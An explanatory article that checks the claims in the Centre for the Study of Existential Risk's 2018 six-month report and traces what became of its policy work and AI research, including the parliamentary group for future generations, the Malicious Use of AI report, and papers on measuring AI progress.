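# The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's 2018 six-month report: what it claimed and how its plans fared

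## What the report was and what it claimed

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge studies threats to human survival. The philosopher Huw Price, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Astronomer Royal Martin Rees founded it in 2012. When the university announced the project that year, the founders hoped it would bring together people from many disciplines to explore technological risks "in both the near and far future". By 2018 CSER described its subject as risks that could lead to "civilizational collapse or human extinction", and it divided its research into four areas: biological risks, the global environment, artificial intelligence, and managing extreme technological risks in general. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), which works only on AI, began as a CSER side project and opened in 2016. The two centres continued to share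 staff and projects.

CSER's research team was newer than the centre's founding date suggests. Its first postdoctoral researcher started in autumn 2015 and most of the others in mid-2016. According to CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* (2016), the team grew from one researcher to eight between September 2015 and August 2016. Papers started to appear during 2017, so 2018 was roughly the first year in which a full team had had time to get work through peer review.

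On 30 November 2018 Haydn Belfield posted an account of CSER's previous six months on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to use evidence to do the most good. Belfield had been CSER's Academic Project Manager since January 2017, according to his University of Oxford profile, *Haydn Belfield*. In the CSER interview *Meet researcher Haydn Belfield*, he recalled that the job advertisement had asked for policy, fundraising and research experience. He had worked in Parliament for several Labour MPs and, before that, for the Centre for Effective Altruism.

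Belfield had written the report with colleagues for CSER's Management Board, which the economist Partha Dasgupta chaired by the following spring. The forum post was, in CSER's words, "a public version of that Report". Belfield gave no reason for publishing it beyond an invitation to subscribe to the newsletter, but the choice of site suggests that it was meant for people who might fund or join CSER as well as those who oversaw it. In June he and his colleague Shahar Avin had met "collaborators and donors" in San Francisco and led workshops at Effective Altruism Global, the movement's conference. Two years earlier Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then the centre's executive director, had apologised on the same forum for not communicating better with that community. The public version contains no budget and no list of things that went wrong.

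The post's full title is *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk: Six Month Report May-October 2018*. Belfield placed the previous board report in May 2018, and the events he listed run from a United Nations summit in May to workshops in October. The report also includes one later event, a November visit to the UN's disarmament research institute in Geneva, so CSER must have revised the text after the period closed. The next report, which CSER posted on 1 May 2019, covers November 2018 to April 2019. The report with "April-September" in its title is for 2019, as the EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* page confirms. These two later reports overlap in April 2019, and both list the same two workshops from the first week of that month, so anyone adding up events across the series would count those workshops twice.

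### Checking the headline claims

Belfield opened with ten headline claims. Five of them carry a number:

- twelve papers
- a special issue of the journal *Futures* with fifteen papers
- five expert workshops
- two public lectures, alongside media coverage
- two new postdoctoral researchers, alongside an administrator and a programme manager

Another announces a new book by Rees. The remaining four have no count: engagement with policy-makers, with academics and with industry, and "continued success in fundraising for CSER's next stage", with no amount given. The report later names the papers, events and people, so a reader can check the counts against those lists.

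The report's count of twelve papers is hard to match to its publication list. Belfield described the twelve by topic (scientific communities and risk, government reactions to disasters, high-yield farming, decision theory, the mapping of AI), and those topics match the list's headings. But the headings cover only nine papers and a further special issue, edited by the philosopher Adrian Currie. The total reaches twelve only if it includes the three papers that CSER researchers contributed to *Futures*. If Belfield counted that way, his first two headlines overlap. Together they suggest 27 papers, but the lists contain 24, half of which have a CSER author. Neither headline figure is false on this reading, but a board member who added them would have counted three papers twice.

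CSER's contribution varied across the twelve publications. Catherine Rhodes was the sole author of a book chapter on scientific freedom and dangerous pathogens. The farming paper, which found that systems using less land per unit of food often also pollute less per unit, has 28 authors, including CSER's Tatsuya Amano. The topics are broad for a centre that many forum readers knew through its AI work. Four of the twelve concern AI or decision theory, and the others include a comparison of how China and Japan protected disaster victims and an argument by Currie that scientific careers don't reward creativity enough for research on unprecedented risks.

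Belfield described five workshops, if a series with the Singaporean government counts as one. He also said in the headline that the workshops had helped establish or consolidate partnerships with several institutions, including the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. His account of the individual workshops does not mention the laboratory, so that claim cannot be traced from the report itself. The report does include both lectures, one on North Korea's nuclear policy and one on measuring natural capital. CSER had listed four lectures in its previous report, so the year's total was six, the annual minimum it had set.

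Belfield named three people under "New Postdoctoral Research Associates", though the headline total is two. He wrote that the third, Asaf Tzachor, was "expected" to join for about a year, which may be why Belfield left Tzachor out of the total.

### The special issue and one of its papers

Most of the *Futures* issue came from outside the centre. Many of its papers began as talks at the first Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk, which CSER organised in 2016 with funding from the Templeton World Charity Foundation and the Future of Life Institute. In their introduction to the issue, *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats* (2018), Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that they wanted to broaden the field and tie it to established work on disaster response, risk analysis and governance. They distinguished global catastrophic risks, which could do serious harm on a planetary scale,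 from existential risks, the severe kind from which humanity could not recover.

Several contributors criticised the field's habits. Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas argued that researchers had focused too much on sudden "knock-out" events such as asteroid strikes and neglected what they called boring apocalypses, in which a civilisation fails slowly through many connected weaknesses. Peter Kareiva and Valerie Carranza thought the greatest environmental danger was ignorance of how ecosystems collapse. Christine Aicardi and colleagues, writing about the Human Brain Project, called speculation about general AI "somewhat premature" and a distraction from the social effects of narrower systems. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that too much attention to some risks can hide others, but denied that attention to one kind must come at the expense of another. They argued that work on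 near-term technology could also help people avoid the long-term dangers. The inclusion of such objections counts in favour of CSER's claim to be building an academic field.

*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (2018), by Avin, Wintle and colleagues, had the widest scope of CSER's own three papers. Earlier researchers had mostly traced single scenarios from cause to mass death. Avin and his co-authors proposed breaking every scenario into the same three parts. The first is a critical system, meaning any system whose disturbance beyond some limit could seriously reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. The second is the mechanism by which the failure spreads around the world, and the third is the failure to prevent or mitigate it.

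An asteroid impact shows how the scheme works. The mitigation failure is that humanity lacks the technology to deflect the asteroid. The spread mechanism is the atmosphere, which carries dust from the impact around the globe. The critical system is the food system, which fails because the dust blocks sunlight for so long. Classifying scenarios this way shows where they overlap. A volcanic super-eruption or a nuclear war could also darken the sky and starve people, so a way of producing food without much sunlight would help against all three, and might deserve more attention than a specialist in any one of them would give it.

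Avin and colleagues sorted eight scenarios by critical system and spread mechanism but left the third dimension out of the table because it would split each scenario into many finer ones. For example, a pandemic that begins with a laboratory accident calls for different precautions from one that begins with poor veterinary surveillance. They also warned that a measure is not a priority just because it is relevant to several risks, since probability, effectiveness and cost still matter. The framework helps researchers map risks and find gaps in that map, but it does not estimate how likely any risk is. Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2024) republished the paper as a chapter, *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risk*, in *An Anthology of Global Risk*.

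This paper went through roughly a year and a half of writing and review before the period in which CSER counted it, May to October 2018. CSER had listed the project as a "paper in preparation" in August 2016, and the journal received the manuscript in May 2017 and accepted it in February 2018. Totals this small change with the schedules of journals and publishers, so the later decline in the headline count is weak evidence of a decline in research. CSER reported seventeen papers and a book in May 2018, twelve papers in November, and seven in each of the two 2019 reports, which also listed books and another special issue.

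### Outputs, outcomes and audience

Almost everything Belfield counted was an output of the centre, such as a paper or a meeting, rather than an outcome, which is a change elsewhere that an output helped to cause. One paper in the *Futures* issue did have an outcome. In it, Natalie Jones, Mark O'Brien and Thomas Ryan surveyed how governments represent the interests of future generations and recommended an All-Party Parliamentary Group on the subject, a cross-party group of members of the UK Parliament with no formal powers. The three then launched one in January 2018, as Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh recorded.

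The group's creation was a change outside the university, and CSER had a part in it, though how large a part is hard to say. CSER credited Cambridge students whom its researchers had mentored, and nobody can tell whether the students would have gone ahead without that mentoring. The group also launched before May 2018, outside the six months the report covers. During those six months it held two events in Parliament, which are outputs rather than changes outside the university.

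Elsewhere Belfield mostly described outcomes as hopes. He wrote that advising policy-makers gave CSER the chance to "hopefully shape the trajectory" of new technologies, and that a workshop on nuclear weapons and cybersecurity "might lead to a paper". He made a stronger claim about the UN summit on AI, writing that CSER and CFI had "helped set the agenda for the next year".

Audience figures fall somewhere between the two categories, since they record other people's behaviour but only its first step. Belfield introduced them by claiming that CSER could now "reach far more people with our research". CSER reported the same measures in May and September 2019, so they are among the few parts of the 2018 report that a reader can track over time.

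| Source of the figure | Newsletter subscribers | Twitter followers | Facebook followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, October 2016 (newsletter) and December 2016 (others) | 4,863 | 778 | 627 |
| 2018 report | 6,394 | 5,184 | 2,049 |
| May 2019 report | 6,602 | 6,343 | 2,208 |
| September 2019 report | 6,942 | 7,842 | 2,537 |

The claims that Twitter followers had "sextupled" and Facebook followers "tripled" are accurate, if anything slightly understated. But the growth was from a low base, measured when most of the researchers had been in post for a few months. The newsletter, which requires a little more commitment from readers, grew by about 31 per cent in two years. It then grew by under 9 per cent between the 2018 report and September 2019, while the Twitter following rose by half.

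Website traffic is harder to follow because each figure covers a different length of time. CSER reported 53,726 visitors since August 2017, then 14,000 over ninety days, then 11,243 over two months. Dividing each figure by its number of months gives a rate that rises from roughly 3,500 to 5,600. But if the counter recorded each person once per period, shorter periods would produce higher monthly rates even without growth.

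These numbers don't show who the followers were, whether they read any research, or whether any were civil servants. They were also small compared with the readership of one newspaper article. In September 2019 CSER reported that a short article by Belfield in the *Daily Mirror*, on the malicious use of AI, had been read more than 100,000 times, over ten times the centre's Twitter following.

The 2018 report drew two comments on the forum. A reader asked what benefits CSER expected from reaching the public through art, referring to an exhibition the centre was supporting. Someone from CSER replied that the exhibition was the artist's own initiative and that she had found the money for it, so the centre could take part at low cost. They also made a general case for engaging broader communities through culture, but admitted that it fell short of "an answer of EA-level rigour".

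## AI policy and industry engagement, and what followed

CSER hoped to reduce risk mainly through the people who write rules and build technology. Newsletter readers and exhibition visitors were a secondary audience. Belfield described the policy and industry work, most of which concerned AI, directly after the report's overview.

### The parliamentary group

The record of what followed is longest for the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh dated its launch to January 2018, but Hilton wrote in *A little bit of funding goes a long way* (2021) that two Cambridge students, Tildy Stokes and Natalie Jones, founded it in autumn 2017. When CSER announced the group, the centre promised to provide its secretariat "in the coming years". Rees became one of the group's first officers.

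The group held two events in the period. One was on the resilience of the electricity system. The other, "How do We Make AI Safe for Humans?", took place in the House of Commons on 19 July 2018. Rees chaired it, and CSER published a summary of the four speakers' arguments.

They disagreed about a good deal. Edward Felten, a former deputy chief technology officer at the White House, expected AI to keep advancing through narrow systems, each good at one kind of task, with no sudden take-off. He told policy-makers to worry more about people losing control, by building systems too complex to understand or secure, than about machines seizing it. Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher at the University of Bath, doubted that any intelligence is more general than Bayes' rule, the formula for revising beliefs from evidence, which machines could already apply. She worried about inequality, because AI would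 make individual skills matter less and workers more interchangeable. In her text for the evening, Bryson (2018) thanked Felten for making clear that an AI-driven singularity was "very unlikely".

Nick Bostrom, who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, then argued that general AI might well arrive within a few decades. He said governments would have to keep it under human control, avoid an international race to build it, and ask whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration.

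Avin came closest to a policy proposal. He told the audience that a government could try to regulate algorithms, hardware, data or talent. He said rules on algorithms would probably fail because ideas spread. He considered hardware far easier to regulate because some countries have much more of it than others, but said governments knew too little about how people were using it.

CSER claimed only that the two events continued its "engagement of UK parliamentarians on existential risk topics", but even this needs qualifying. Sam Hilton, who took over the secretariat of the APPG for Future Generations the following spring, wrote in the group's 2020 impact report that few parliamentarians had attended its events up to that point, though many outside guests had. The experts who spoke in July disagreed about whether CSER's central worry about AI was realistic.

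The group became more active once it had paid staff. From March 2019, its two coordinators, Hilton and Caroline Baylon, shared the equivalent of one full-time job. Over the next fifteen months they ran eleven events on about £38,000, and the membership list grew from 23 parliamentarians to 75. The Centre for Effective Altruism and three other funders provided the money, while CSER hosted the secretariat and gave some staff time.

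Their main success came in spring 2020, when the House of Lords agreed to set up a one-year committee on how the UK assesses and manages risk. Rees and sixteen other members of the group had supported the request. The committee could demand evidence from the government, which would have to respond to its recommendations. Hilton thought no one else had been calling for a general inquiry of this kind, but wrote that the group had "not yet led to any concrete changes in UK policy or law".

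Five years later, Hilton posted *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective* under the name weeatquince (2025). Hilton found noticeable improvement in how the government identified risks. It now looked at some risks over five years instead of two, and it seemed to rely less on a single "reasonable worst-case" scenario. The group had raised both points. The public risk register still left out very unlikely catastrophes such as super-volcanoes. It also left out AI risk, though other government documents discussed AI. Hilton saw minimal progress on accountability for managing risks and no public change to the spending rules.

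The group nearly ended in early 2024, when a family emergency took Baylon, by then its only member of staff, to the United States and there was no money for a replacement. It came off Parliament's register that March. Baylon began rebuilding the group in mid-2025, and by November it had registered again and was holding events. Its inquiry into long-term policy-making, which had taken up about a fifth of the coordinators' time in their first fifteen months, was still unpublished in December 2025.

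### Trust in AI at the United Nations

A joint team from CSER and CFI ran one of the four tracks at the AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva in May 2018. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, organised the summit to find ways for AI to serve the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. According to ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit*, the goal was to launch projects that people could carry out in the following months.

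The team's track was on trust in AI, which CSER's *UN Conference* (2018) divided into three dimensions: trust among the communities that AI affects, trust across cultural differences, and systems that deserve to be trusted. The morning and afternoon sessions took these in turn and presented nine projects, three per session. ITU's captions record Jess Whittlestone of CFI, for example, introducing a project on closing the gap between policy and technical work. They also record Liu Zhe, a philosopher at Peking University, beginning another talk by telling the audience that he had come for their help and not to present his own ideas.

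The organisers hoped that the nine projects would be the first of many. In the opening session, they described the day as the starting point for TrustFactory, a "global incubator for building trust in AI" in the wording of ITU's captions. Huw Price and Francesca Rossi, an IBM researcher who also held a post at CFI, presented TrustFactory again in the summit's closing pitches, according to Digital Watch's *Ideas for impact*.

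CSER claimed that the team could shape which topics policy-makers discussed. This is true almost by definition, since the leaders of a track choose its topics. CSER also claimed that the team "helped set the agenda for the next year", but it published that claim in November 2018, when half of the year in question was still to come.

There is little later evidence for it. *Rough notes from the AI for Global Good Summit* (2018), an attendee's blog post, said it was "hard to tell" whether the summit had started new collaborations. Most of the projects presented had already been proposed or started before the summit, and the attendee saw no clear plan for keeping participants in touch. CSER's two 2019 reports do not list TrustFactory or the nine projects among its policy and industry work.

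One strand of this work may have continued in July 2019, when Price, Yang Liu and Ó hÉigeartaigh led a workshop in Cambridge on cross-cultural trust in AI. The workshop aimed to connect existing efforts at dialogue between China and the West, and Liu Zhe was among the guests. CSER did not link it to the summit, but the theme and some of the people were the same. If the track did set an agenda, the best evidence is in Cambridge's programme rather than the UN's.

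### *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*

Avin spent much of 2018 briefing people on *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report that had come out that February. He and Miles Brundage were its lead authors. Four of its 26 authors worked at CSER, and the others included Bryson and several researchers at OpenAI, so any influence it had belongs to a large group. The report contains three forecasts about how AI would change security threats:

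- **Existing threats would expand.** AI would do work that had needed skilled people, so attacks would become cheaper. More people could carry them out, more often and against more targets.
- **New threats would appear.** Attackers would use AI for things that humans could not practically do, and would exploit weaknesses in the AI systems that defenders use.
- **The typical attack would change.** Attacks would become more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace to their source.

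The UK's National Cyber Security Centre later reached similar conclusions. In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024), it expected AI to increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years, mainly by improving existing tactics, and to help less skilled attackers. This matches the first forecast most closely. The centre also expected AI to make reconnaissance and social engineering (tricking people into giving access) more effective and harder to detect, which is close to the third. These were also forecasts, so they show that later experts agreed with the 2018 report, but not that its predictions had come true.

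Avin presented the report to the UK Cabinet Office, a US national laboratory, the Dutch Embassy and a workshop at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. CSER described these briefings as outputs, calling them "extensive engagement", and did not claim that they affected any of the four audiences. Good forecasts don't show that the briefings had an effect either.

### The European Union's guidelines

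In December 2018, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published draft ethics guidelines for AI and asked for comments. Belfield and Avin sent a response that drew attention to the recommendations in the *Malicious Use* report, and Belfield posted it on the EA Forum on 8 March 2019. In May, CSER made a larger claim than it had in 2018, writing that the advice had "helped influence the EU's Ethics Guidelines, affecting behaviour across Europe".

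The expert group had published the final guidelines on 8 April, about three weeks earlier. They were voluntary, and few organisations could have changed their behaviour in that time. In September, CSER worded its claim more carefully, saying that the guidelines "reflected" the advice and were "likely to affect" policy and corporate behaviour. But the same report's list of highlights still included "influencing the EU AI ethics guidelines". That is a stronger claim, because it implies that the guidelines would have been different without the advice, whereas they could reflect the advice simply by agreeing with it.

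The final guidelines do overlap with the *Malicious Use* report on one central point. They ask developers to consider abuse by malicious actors and dual-use applications, meaning harmful uses of a system built for harmless ones. *Malicious Use* had urged AI researchers to take the same problem seriously. But the expert group recorded comments from more than 500 contributors, and any of them might have raised a concern as common as security. To show influence, CSER would have needed to identify wording that was added after the draft and met a request few others had made. It pointed to no particular passage in either report, so readers can't tell whether its advice helped.

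CSER's September prediction about policy has held up better than its May claim about behaviour. The preamble to the EU's 2024 AI Act refers to the seven principles in the guidelines that Belfield and Avin tried to improve, so the guidelines did turn out to matter.

There is clearer evidence that a submission to the UN was at least noticed by its intended readers. Researchers from CSER and the Future of Humanity Institute advised the UN Secretary-General's panel on digital cooperation about the international governance of AI. The panel received more than 150 submissions and chose theirs as one of five to highlight at an online "town hall". CSER claimed only that the advice "may influence global policy-makers".

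### Start-ups, Arm and Singapore

CSER hoped to affect companies as well as governments. Avin contributed to an AI ethics framework for start-ups by Digital Catapult, a UK government-funded technology innovation centre. CSER said the aim was to reach companies early, "when they are more easily influenced". This is sensible because a young company has fewer products and habits to change. But the framework could only work if start-ups used it and built something differently as a result, and CSER gave no figures for either.

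Avin and Ó hÉigeartaigh also gave a presentation at Arm, the Cambridge chip designer. Avin had told the audience in Parliament that hardware was a more promising target for regulation than algorithms, so Arm was a natural company to approach. CSER said the purpose of such contacts was to learn about industrial research and to nudge "powerful companies towards more responsible practices". One presentation could plausibly have taught CSER something about industrial research, but CSER gave no example of a company it had nudged in this way.

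In September 2018 CSER and CFI organised the Singapore workshops, a series on existential risk, foresight and AI, with the Centre for Strategic Futures, part of the Singaporean Prime Minister's Office. Helping to run the series took more effort from that office than listening to a briefing would have. CSER reported a benefit to itself, that the series "helped consolidate our relationship" with the government, but did not mention any decision in Singapore that the workshops had informed.

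Digital Catapult, Arm and Singapore do not appear in the lists of engagements in the two 2019 reports. By then, CSER's industry work involved AI laboratories more closely. Avin had run more than thirty exercises in which participants, some of them from leading labs, acted out possible AI futures. Belfield spent a month at a leading AI company in San Francisco, working on a joint report with other organisations, and contributed to two reports on when researchers should publish or release their work. CSER also gave more detail about one partnership from the 2018 headlines, reporting that Catherine Rhodes attended a workshop on emerging technologies and national security with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory in June 2019.

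### Why influence is hard to attribute

The forum user Larks, who reviewed AI safety organisations for donors at the end of 2018, wrote that strategic research like CSER's goes along with outreach, such as lobbying the UK government, "which is hard to evaluate and assign responsibility for". Larks therefore judged organisations mainly by their papers. This method avoids rewarding unsupported claims of influence, but it also gives almost no credit for setting up a parliamentary group or working with the UN, even if that work succeeded.

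Part of the difficulty is that many people advise governments. Hilton called the policy world "incredibly crowded", with several groups pressing for change on even the most obscure issues. Officials also make many decisions in private, and a change may come years after the meeting that prompted it. By then, other organisations have usually called for the change too.

Credit can also mean two different things, which Hilton scored separately in reviews of the parliamentary group. Attribution is the group's share of all the outside work that went into a change, so the shares of everyone involved add up to 100 per cent. The counterfactual score is the chance that the change would not have happened without the group. These scores can add up to more than 100 per cent, because if a change needed a step from each of ten organisations, all ten can correctly claim a score of 100 per cent. When a centre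 writes that it "helped", it is usually making a counterfactual claim, but readers may take it as a claim about the centre's share.

Hilton's revised scores in December 2025 were:

| Change | Importance | Attribution | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lords committee, and a government promise to review its risk assessment | Medium (earlier: high) | 50% | 67% |
| Scottish plans for a Future Generations Commissioner | Low (earlier: medium) | 45% (earlier: 95%) | 95% |

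These estimates are Hilton's alone, Hilton had helped to run the project, and the percentages look more exact than they can be. But most of the revisions went against Hilton's interest, which makes them more believable. Hilton halved the attribution score for Scotland because other organisations had kept up the pressure since 2021, which could not have been known at the time of the first review. CSER's share of the credit is smaller still, because others paid for the secretariat it hosted.

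Hilton also complained that effective altruism organisations often count meetings and newspaper mentions as impact. Most of the policy items in the 2018 report are meetings.

Ó hÉigeartaigh offered a reason to value such meetings anyway. Some forum readers thought that work on biodiversity might distract officials from greater dangers, and one doubted that careful framing would make much difference. He replied in the comments on CSER's May 2019 report that attention to risk is not fixed, and said that existential risk had seemed a "flaky" subject not long before. He argued that researchers who do useful work on risks that governments already recognise earn trust and learn how policy gets made, which would help later when someone has a specific measure to propose against a larger danger. He expected progress to come from a few big opportunities that many smaller efforts had made possible.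 He thought the time for a hard push on governments about advanced AI had not yet come.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's account draws on his experience with policy-makers and is plausible, but it is hard to test. A centre could report many meetings and no change in policy for years, whether it was building trust or wasting its time.

Repeat invitations are one early sign that could help distinguish them. By May 2019 CSER researchers had advised the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the UK's national advisory body on AI, and by September four researchers from CSER and CFI had joined the Centre for a one-day workshop on foresight and misinformation. Ó hÉigeartaigh's account would predict this, though officials may also invite people back because they enjoy the discussion.

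## AI papers and workshops, and what they led to

Research is easier to judge than influence on officials, because anyone can read a paper and see what its authors did next. Three of the twelve publications in the 2018 report are about how to describe and measure AI, and a fourth is about a puzzle in decision theory. Besides the meetings in Singapore, CSER ran or helped organise workshops on five AI topics, starting in July 2018. Most were part of a series.

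### Two maps of AI

Ó hÉigeartaigh worked on all three measurement papers and Avin on two, but nobody from CSER was first author on any of them. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist at the Universitat Politècnica de València, is the last author of all three. In 2017 he published a book on measuring natural and artificial intelligence.

In *The Facets of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Martínez-Plumed, Loe and colleagues studied how AI research had changed by counting topics in twenty years of papers from two leading conferences and in an archive of AI documents covering about fifty years. Only machine learning rose clearly in both sources. Knowledge representation and heuristic search declined, and chess, a favourite test in the 1980s and 1990s, became less common after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov.

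Keywords go in and out of fashion, so the team also proposed nine "facets" along which the field can shift. One runs from specific systems to general ones, another from theory to experiment, and a third covers whether universities, companies, governments or independents drive the work. On their data, AI had been moving towards specific systems, experiment and industry.

Martínez-Plumed and his colleagues warned readers not to use the charts for forecasting, because some trends peak and others come in cycles. They thought the charts would be more useful for finding unpopular areas that deserved support in case the dominant approach stalled. The warning about forecasting was a good one, because the charts showed the field turning towards systems built for particular tasks, and a few years later general-purpose language models dominated it.

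*Mapping Intelligence* (2018), by Bhatnagar, Alexandrova and colleagues, proposed an "atlas of intelligence" covering people, other animals, AI systems, and hybrids and groups of these. Researchers often compared machines with animals without specifying which abilities they meant, for example by asking whether AI had reached the level of a rat. The atlas would combine an inventory of intelligent systems with a catalogue of tests and a shared store of results.

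The sixteen authors found a trade-off in existing maps of this kind. Maps that covered many sorts of mind rested mostly on intuition, while those based on measurements compared only a few species or systems. Even measured charts could mislead. For example, researchers often plotted AI scores on Atari games as a percentage of the human score. These charts really compared machines with one another, not with people, because humans always sat at 100 per cent, however much less practice they needed.

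The atlas was still a proposal. A preliminary survey of possible users was generally positive, but the team used it to look for omissions and did not treat it as proof of demand. They advised starting with a small part of the project. In 2019 Hernández-Orallo helped organise the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition that gave AI agents tasks adapted from research on animal cognition. An atlas could use the results of such tests.

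### Counting what progress costs

The third paper, *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress* (2018), has the most developed argument. Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues complained that researchers tracked how well systems performed but mostly ignored the resources needed to achieve that performance. They listed eight kinds: data, expert knowledge, software, hardware, human labour such as labelling and supervision, computation, network facilities and time.

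In the simplest case, a system's value to a user is the benefit of its performance minus the cost of each resource. These costs recur over the system's life. If a developer spends S to create a system and A to adapt it for each of n users, the total is S + nA and the average per user is S/n + A. As n grows, the average approaches A. Early speech recognition needed hours of customisation for each user, so a developer could save money overall by spending more at the start on a general system that needed none. Some of the burden may fall on other people. A company that automates its call centre saves on wages, but its customers lose time and patience.

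Users weigh these costs differently, so no single score will suit them all. A large technology company may accept a huge computing bill for a modest improvement that would be useless to a student. The paper therefore borrows an idea from economics. One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. The systems that no other system dominates form the Pareto surface, or Pareto front, and anything that pushes this surface outwards is an advance. A method that gets the same result with half the data counts as progress even if it sets no performance record.

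One of their two case studies compared DeepMind's Go programs on strength of play, computation and human help. They measured human help by the strength of the players each program had learned from. AlphaGo Zero dominated AlphaGo Fan, an early version, because it was stronger, needed less computation and used no human games. The front consisted of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Lee, the version that played Lee Sedol.

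AlphaZero, which could also play chess and shogi, was not on the front, but the paper still called it a breakthrough because of its generality. This is reasonable, but it reveals a weakness in the method, which is that the front depends on which dimensions are included. If generality were added as a fourth dimension, AlphaZero would be on the front. Each extra dimension gives a system another chance to be best at something, so with enough dimensions almost no system is dominated.

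Missing data caused a more practical problem. Avin and his co-authors said that none of the Go papers reported hardware, and neither did any of the twenty entries in their second case study, on Atari games. They had to estimate the computation behind some of the Atari results. They asked researchers to report the whole range of trade-offs a method allows, and asked benchmark organisers to reward any improvement to the front. They thought the front could also help security by showing when a powerful capability had become cheap enough for malicious actors. Avin and Miles Brundage, who led the *Malicious Use* report, both worked on this paper.

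Amazon's Ergo shows how the method works on current systems. Amazon (2026) introduced the model, whose weights anyone can download, on 1 December 2026 and published results from its own software engineering test. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reported Amazon's statement that Ergo was about 3.5 times as fast as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost. The approximate figures for Opus below follow from those ratios.

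| Model | Tasks passed | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.3% | about $14 | about 50 minutes |
| Ergo | 65.4% | $1.41 | 14.3 minutes |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 58.6% | $1.58 | 21.7 minutes |

Ergo dominates Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, because it is better in every column. Neither Ergo nor Opus dominates the other, so among these three models both are on the front.

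Whether Opus or Ergo is the better choice depends on how much a finished task is worth. Opus passes about 20 more tasks in every hundred and costs about $12.70 more per attempt. For someone who tries each task once and ignores time, Opus is the better buy if a success is worth more than roughly $64, and Ergo is better if it is worth less. Time spent checking failed work would lower that threshold. The Rundown AI also warned that retries and human review could reduce Ergo's savings.

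The results also depend on the choice of test. On DeepSWE, a public coding benchmark, Amazon gave Kimi 77.9 per cent, Ergo 74.2 and Opus 71.3, the reverse of their order by company. A buyer who counted both tests would have to put Kimi back on the front. Martínez-Plumed and Avin's team had also noted that benchmarks vary in how well they represent the work people care about.

Amazon's customers want to know its prices, so the company had reason to publish them even without the 2018 paper. The paper's influence is easier to see in its authors' later work. Hernández-Orallo, now also a director of research at CFI, has continued to study the resources AI requires, including the energy systems use when they run. He and Martínez-Plumed have also studied what performance scores mean.

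They wrote *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) with Lexin Zhou, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and others, and *Nature* published it in 2026. It introduced a method called ADeLe, in which a language model rates how much each test question demands on a set of scales, such as reasoning or knowledge of a subject. The researchers compare those ratings with the questions an AI system got right and wrong to build a profile of its abilities, which they use to predict how it will do on new questions. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, the first version has 18 scales and 16,108 rated questions from 20 benchmarks.

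Like the 2018 paper, this work treats single scores as inadequate, but it measures abilities instead of costs. That makes it closer to the atlas, which also needed scales that researchers could apply to very different systems. CSER deserves only a small share of the credit, because Hernández-Orallo was studying evaluation before the collaboration, the Leverhulme Trust supported the atlas through CFI, and ADeLe came from researchers at CFI, Microsoft and Princeton. But the partnership with CSER did last. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-authored several later papers with Hernández-Orallo, and Avin joined them for a 2020 paper that matched types of AI to safety problems.

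The evaluation work, which began with research on measurement, has also reached regulators. Hernández-Orallo sits on the scientific panel of the EU AI Office and contributed to a paper the office led in *Science* on how far AI risk evaluations should go. This is a more direct route to policy than most of the briefings in the 2018 report.

### Predicting one's own choice

CSER listed its decision theory paper under "issues in decision theory relevant to advanced artificial intelligence", but the argument applies to any agent. In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, Liu and Price (2019) asked whether someone can believe that she is, say, 70 per cent likely to do something while she is still deciding whether to do it. The philosopher Isaac Levi thought not, and summed up the view as "deliberation crowds out prediction". A planning program would face a version of the question if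 its model of the world included itself.

Liu and Price began with Frank Ramsey, who argued in the 1920s that the degree of a belief is the extent to which a person will act on it. Bets make this measurable. If a bet pays α when p is true and β when it is false, its expected utility is P(p)U(α) + (1 − P(p))U(β), where P is the person's probability and U is the value she places on each prize. An observer can work out both P and U from the bets she takes.

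Now suppose she is considering bet A, and someone wants to measure her belief that she will accept it. The obvious method is to offer a second bet, B, which pays γ if she accepts A and δ if she doesn't. She has four options:

| Her choice | What it is worth to her |
|---|---|
| Accept both | γ plus the expected value of A |
| Reject A, accept B | δ |
| Accept A, reject B | The expected value of A |
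| Reject both | No change |

The table doesn't include her probability of accepting A. She controls whether B pays γ or δ, so B just adds a prize to one of her options. Her decision may show which prizes she prefers, but it can't show how uncertain she is about her own choice.

Liu and Price made clear that the result applies only to choices a person is making now. She can bet on what she will do next year, because she can treat her future self almost as another person. The result also depends on Ramsey's definition of belief. Liu and Price imagined someone whose phone assistant constantly estimates the probability of the owner's next action. If the person and the phone together count as one agent, that agent does have probabilities for its current choices.

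Liu and Price thought that many disputes about the slogan were over the meaning of words. James Joyce, a philosopher who rejects the slogan, treats an intention as a kind of belief, while Ramsey's followers keep the two apart. Yet Joyce also holds that a person who is deliberating may ignore evidence about what she is likely to do. Liu and Price consider this the important point, and both sides already accept it.

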